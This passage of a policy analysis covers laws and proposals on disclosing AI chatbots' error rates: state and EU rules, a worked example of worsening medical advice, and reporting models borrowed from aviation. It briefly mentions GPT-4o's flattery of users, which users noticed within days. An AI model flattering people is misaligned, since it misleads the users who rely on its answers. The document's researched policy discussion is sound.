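New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks, gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits would be useful for confirming an error rate, but the law doesn't require developers to produce one.

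California's SB 243 is different because it concerns ordinary conversations. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. From July 2027, the companies that run them must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the reports on its website.

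The number is public and comes from real traffic, but it counts what the chatbot did right. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users in crisis. One refers 9,000 of them to a helpline and the other refers 3,000. The second company failed 7,000 people, yet a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that its users were in less distress. To turn the count into an error rate, the companies would also have to estimate how many users needed a referral and didn't get one. The law already requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, so adding that estimate would be a modest change.

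| Rule and starting date | Who must act | What they measure or report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 (August 2026) | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance in use, by their own methods | Authorities, as part of the documentation | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 73 (August 2026) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | Nothing |
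| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Tested and expected accuracy | Deployers | The instructions for most Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) and the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Systemic risks and serious incidents | AI Office | Some summaries |
| SB 53, California (January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks and critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks, model reports and a yearly summary of incidents |
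| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical incidents | State officials | Frameworks |
| SB 315, Illinois (January 2027, audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Critical incidents and audits | State officials and auditors | Frameworks |
| SB 243, California (reports from July 2027) | Companies that run companion chatbots | Crisis referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports |

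The Digital Omnibus and the Illinois law, both added in 2026, don't change what the law requires on error rates or who sees them. The Omnibus gives companies a legal basis, under strict conditions, for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. EU lawmakers could remove one of the obstacles in data-protection law by writing a similar provision for measuring errors, but they haven't.

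### When a chatbot's medical advice gets worse

Suppose a chatbot answers five million medical questions a day, and 20 of every 100,000 answers are harmful. On March 1 the developer releases an update that makes the chatbot better at coding but raises the rate of harmful medical answers to 40 per 100,000. Harmful answers rise from 1,000 a day to 2,000.

Under present law, possibly nobody outside the company would find out. The chatbot has no stated medical purpose, so it isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Article 55 would require a report if the developer linked a serious injury to the model, but the developer may never hear about the injury. Even then, the report would cover one patient, not the doubled error rate. The Georgetown University research centre CSET explains that the Code of Practice calls for a new risk assessment before a significant update. But a developer checking whether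 the model helps with bioweapons could easily miss worse advice about blood thinners. SB 53 wouldn't apply because each harmful answer affects one person.

The result could be different if the company sold the same chatbot as a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. They must also decide in advance how they will detect such an increase and over what period. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a duty to report a worsening error rate. A rise in the rate triggers the report, so nobody has to prove that one answer injured one patient. But the report goes to regulators, and a company can usually avoid the regulation by not claiming a medical purpose.

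If the developer notices the problem and withdraws the update at once, it makes little difference whom the law requires it to tell. Disclosure matters more when the developer doesn't look for the problem, or finds it but keeps the update because users like the better coding. Users forced OpenAI to confront GPT-4o's flattery within days because the flattery was obvious. They are less likely to catch dosing errors, because most people can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

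### Telling the public

If the developer had to publish its rate every quarter, a month after the quarter ended, the first report would come out at the end of April. It would average two months at the old rate with one at the new rate and show about 27 harmful answers per 100,000, so a doubling would look like a rise of a third. The next report, at the end of July, would show the full rate of 40, after about 150,000 extra harmful answers. Monthly reports with the same one-month delay would show the full doubling at the end of April, after about 60,000 extra harmful answers.

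Publication is slow, but it reaches people no regulator would think to contact. A pharmacist could warn customers, a journalist could ask the company why it kept the update, and a user with kidney disease could stop relying on the chatbot for doses. Most users will never read the report, but they could still benefit if a few newspapers did and the company wanted to avoid bad press.

Publication also gives the developer a stronger reason to game its definitions than a confidential report would.

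### Telling regulators in confidence

A duty to report confidentially to the regulator could work faster. If the developer graded 100,000 medical answers a week, it would see the number of harmful ones rise from about 20 to about 40, and within two weeks it would be fairly sure that something had changed. If it then had 15 days to report, the regulator would know by the end of March, after about 30,000 extra harmful answers.

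The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The office can request information, carry out inspections and restrict a system that breaks the Act. But a general chatbot that gives worse medical advice may not be breaking any of the Act's rules, so the office might know about the problem and be able to do little more than ask the company to fix it.

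Aviation provides the best case for secrecy. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it adds reports to a public database, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish the people who sent them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty for it, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

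The bargain makes sense because the pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake. If she misheard an altitude and corrected it before anyone noticed, punishing her for reporting it would stop her from reporting anything again. An employee at an AI company who sees engineers ignore a warning is in a similar position, and so is a doctor who nearly followed a chatbot's wrong advice.

A developer can calculate an error rate from its own logs, whether or not anyone admits a mistake. Many US airlines similarly analyse data from routine flights to find out, for instance, how often crews approach a runway too fast. They share combined figures with the FAA, which has agreed not to use the data against them or their staff except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines can also compare themselves with a pooled industry figure without seeing their rivals' results. This is a good model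 for AI companies that fear lawsuits, since it would let them learn from each other's failures without giving anyone a ranking of companies.

Passengers give up quite a lot in return. They can't find out which airline has the most unsafe approaches, and they have to trust the FAA to deal with the worst ones. Pilots' reports don't make up for this, because they are voluntary and can't show how common a problem is.

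NASA once tried to measure how often things went wrong on flights by surveying tens of thousands of randomly chosen pilots. In 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines and the airlines' business. After criticism in Congress, it released an edited version on the last day of the year. The survey had accuracy problems, but NASA's initial concern about public confidence and the airlines' business would apply to almost any bad error rate.

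Secrecy is also easier to accept in aviation because much other safety information is public. Investigators publish detailed crash reports, and governments publish the number of flights, so anyone can calculate the rate of fatal accidents. If confidential monitoring failed, the public would eventually see that rate rise. For chatbots, nobody outside the companies has a reliable count of injuries or of total use. Copying aviation's secrecy without its public accident statistics would therefore leave the regulator without the main check on its work.

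### Telling business customers

Within hours of a warning, a hospital group that had built the chatbot into its patient app could return to the earlier version (if the developer still offered it), block questions about doses, or have nurses check the answers. If its contract required notice within three days of the developer confirming the problem, the group would know by about March 18. By then the chatbot would have given about 17,000 extra harmful answers across the whole service.

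The hospital couldn't easily find the problem alone. If its patients ask 2,000 medical questions a week, the update would raise the number of harmful answers from about two to about four every five weeks. Even if staff checked every answer, they would need many months to be confident that the rate had changed. A customer can rely on its own tests for common errors, but it needs the developer's figures for rare ones because only the developer has enough traffic.

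Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission if it believes the model's developer has broken its duties, including the duty to give downstream companies certain information. The Act doesn't list observed error rates among that information, so a customer who wants them has to negotiate. A national health service could probably insist on getting them, but a clinic with 12 doctors would have to accept the standard terms.

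This option fails to protect people who use the chatbot directly. The hospital's patients would be safer by mid-March, while people asking the same questions at home would keep getting the worse answers. A confidentiality clause might also prevent the hospital from warning them.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the doubling | When | Extra harmful answers by then | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
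| Present law, general chatbot | Perhaps only the developer | Whenever it looks | Unknown | Withdraw the update |
| Quarterly public report | Everyone | End of July, with a partial sign in April | About 150,000 | Stop using it for medical questions, or put pressure on the developer |
| Monthly public report | Everyone | End of April | About 60,000 | The same |
| Confidential alert | Regulator | End of March | About 30,000 | Investigate, and order a fix if it has the power |
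| Contractual notice | Business customers | Mid-March | About 17,000 | Return to the old version, block questions or check answers |

A law could require a developer to alert the regulator and its business customers as soon as it confirmed a large increase in its error rate, and to publish the monthly rate later. The delay would give the developer time to fix the problem before the increase became public, and the published rate would let outsiders see whether the regulator had acted.

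### Small developers

Large developers can measure error rates fairly cheaply because they already have the staff, the graders and the traffic. A company with six employees and a homework chatbot may have none of these. But being small doesn't make a company's chatbot safer, and a child in distress may be worse off with a small companion app than with ChatGPT.

Common errors can be measured with a small sample. If about 5% of the homework chatbot's answers are wrong, a teacher who checks 400 random answers will get an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points. At three minutes each, that takes 20 hours. Rare failures are much harder to measure. If the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and three in 100,000 are dangerous, it will produce about 11 dangerous answers in a year. The company would have to check every answer to find them all, and the yearly total could double or halve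 by chance.

The state laws on frontier models exempt small companies by setting thresholds for training compute and revenue. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report to California's governor, point out that lawmakers can also base thresholds on a model's effects, such as its number of users, and should choose according to the rule's purpose. For error rates, the number of users is the better basis. Training compute is a rough guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a poor guide to how many people will get a wrong answer. An app with 20 million users could run on a model small enough to fall below every compute threshold in these laws.

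A lighter duty would still be useful for small companies below the threshold. They could publish the rate of one or two common errors once a year and report serious incidents as they occur. If a small company builds its app on a larger developer's model and has no graders of its own, the larger developer could run its graders on a sample of the app's traffic. The larger developer would then be assessing its own product, so someone else should check a few of the results.

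### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. These developers may see no user traffic, and without it they can't measure an error rate on real use. A law that required that rate would in effect ban such releases or make developers add software that sends data about users back to them. One of the main reasons a hospital or law firm runs its own copy is to keep its conversations private, and such software would defeat that purpose.

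Narayanan and Kapoor would make the company running the service responsible, which works well for large hosts. Suppose three companies host the same model. The first handles 6 million replies a month and has 20 failures per 100,000, the second handles 3 million and has 50, and the third handles 1 million and has 100. Together they have 3,700 failures in 10 million replies, or 37 per 100,000. The separate rates are more useful than the total because they may show that the third host has left out a filter or compressed the model too heavily, though it may also just have more difficult users.

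Companies that host open-weight models often promise not to keep or read their customers' conversations, and they can't see what happens on private computers. Nobody can therefore measure the error rate across all copies of such a model, so a published figure should state which services it covers. Developers such as DeepSeek, which offer a chatbot as well as the weights, could publish the rate for their own chatbot, but that rate wouldn't describe a copy that somebody had retrained to ignore its safeguards.

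The developer can still make a rough forecast for ordinary chat by replaying public conversations before release, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. Outsiders can do the same. With open-weight models, they can also test the exact version people are running, which the developer can't replace without their knowledge.

In the medical example, nobody would receive an open-weight update automatically, so a hospital could keep the old version until it had tested the new one. But the developer couldn't withdraw a faulty update from people who had already downloaded it, and would have no list of them to warn. A confidential alert to a regulator wouldn't reach them either, so only a public notice could reach everyone running the faulty version.
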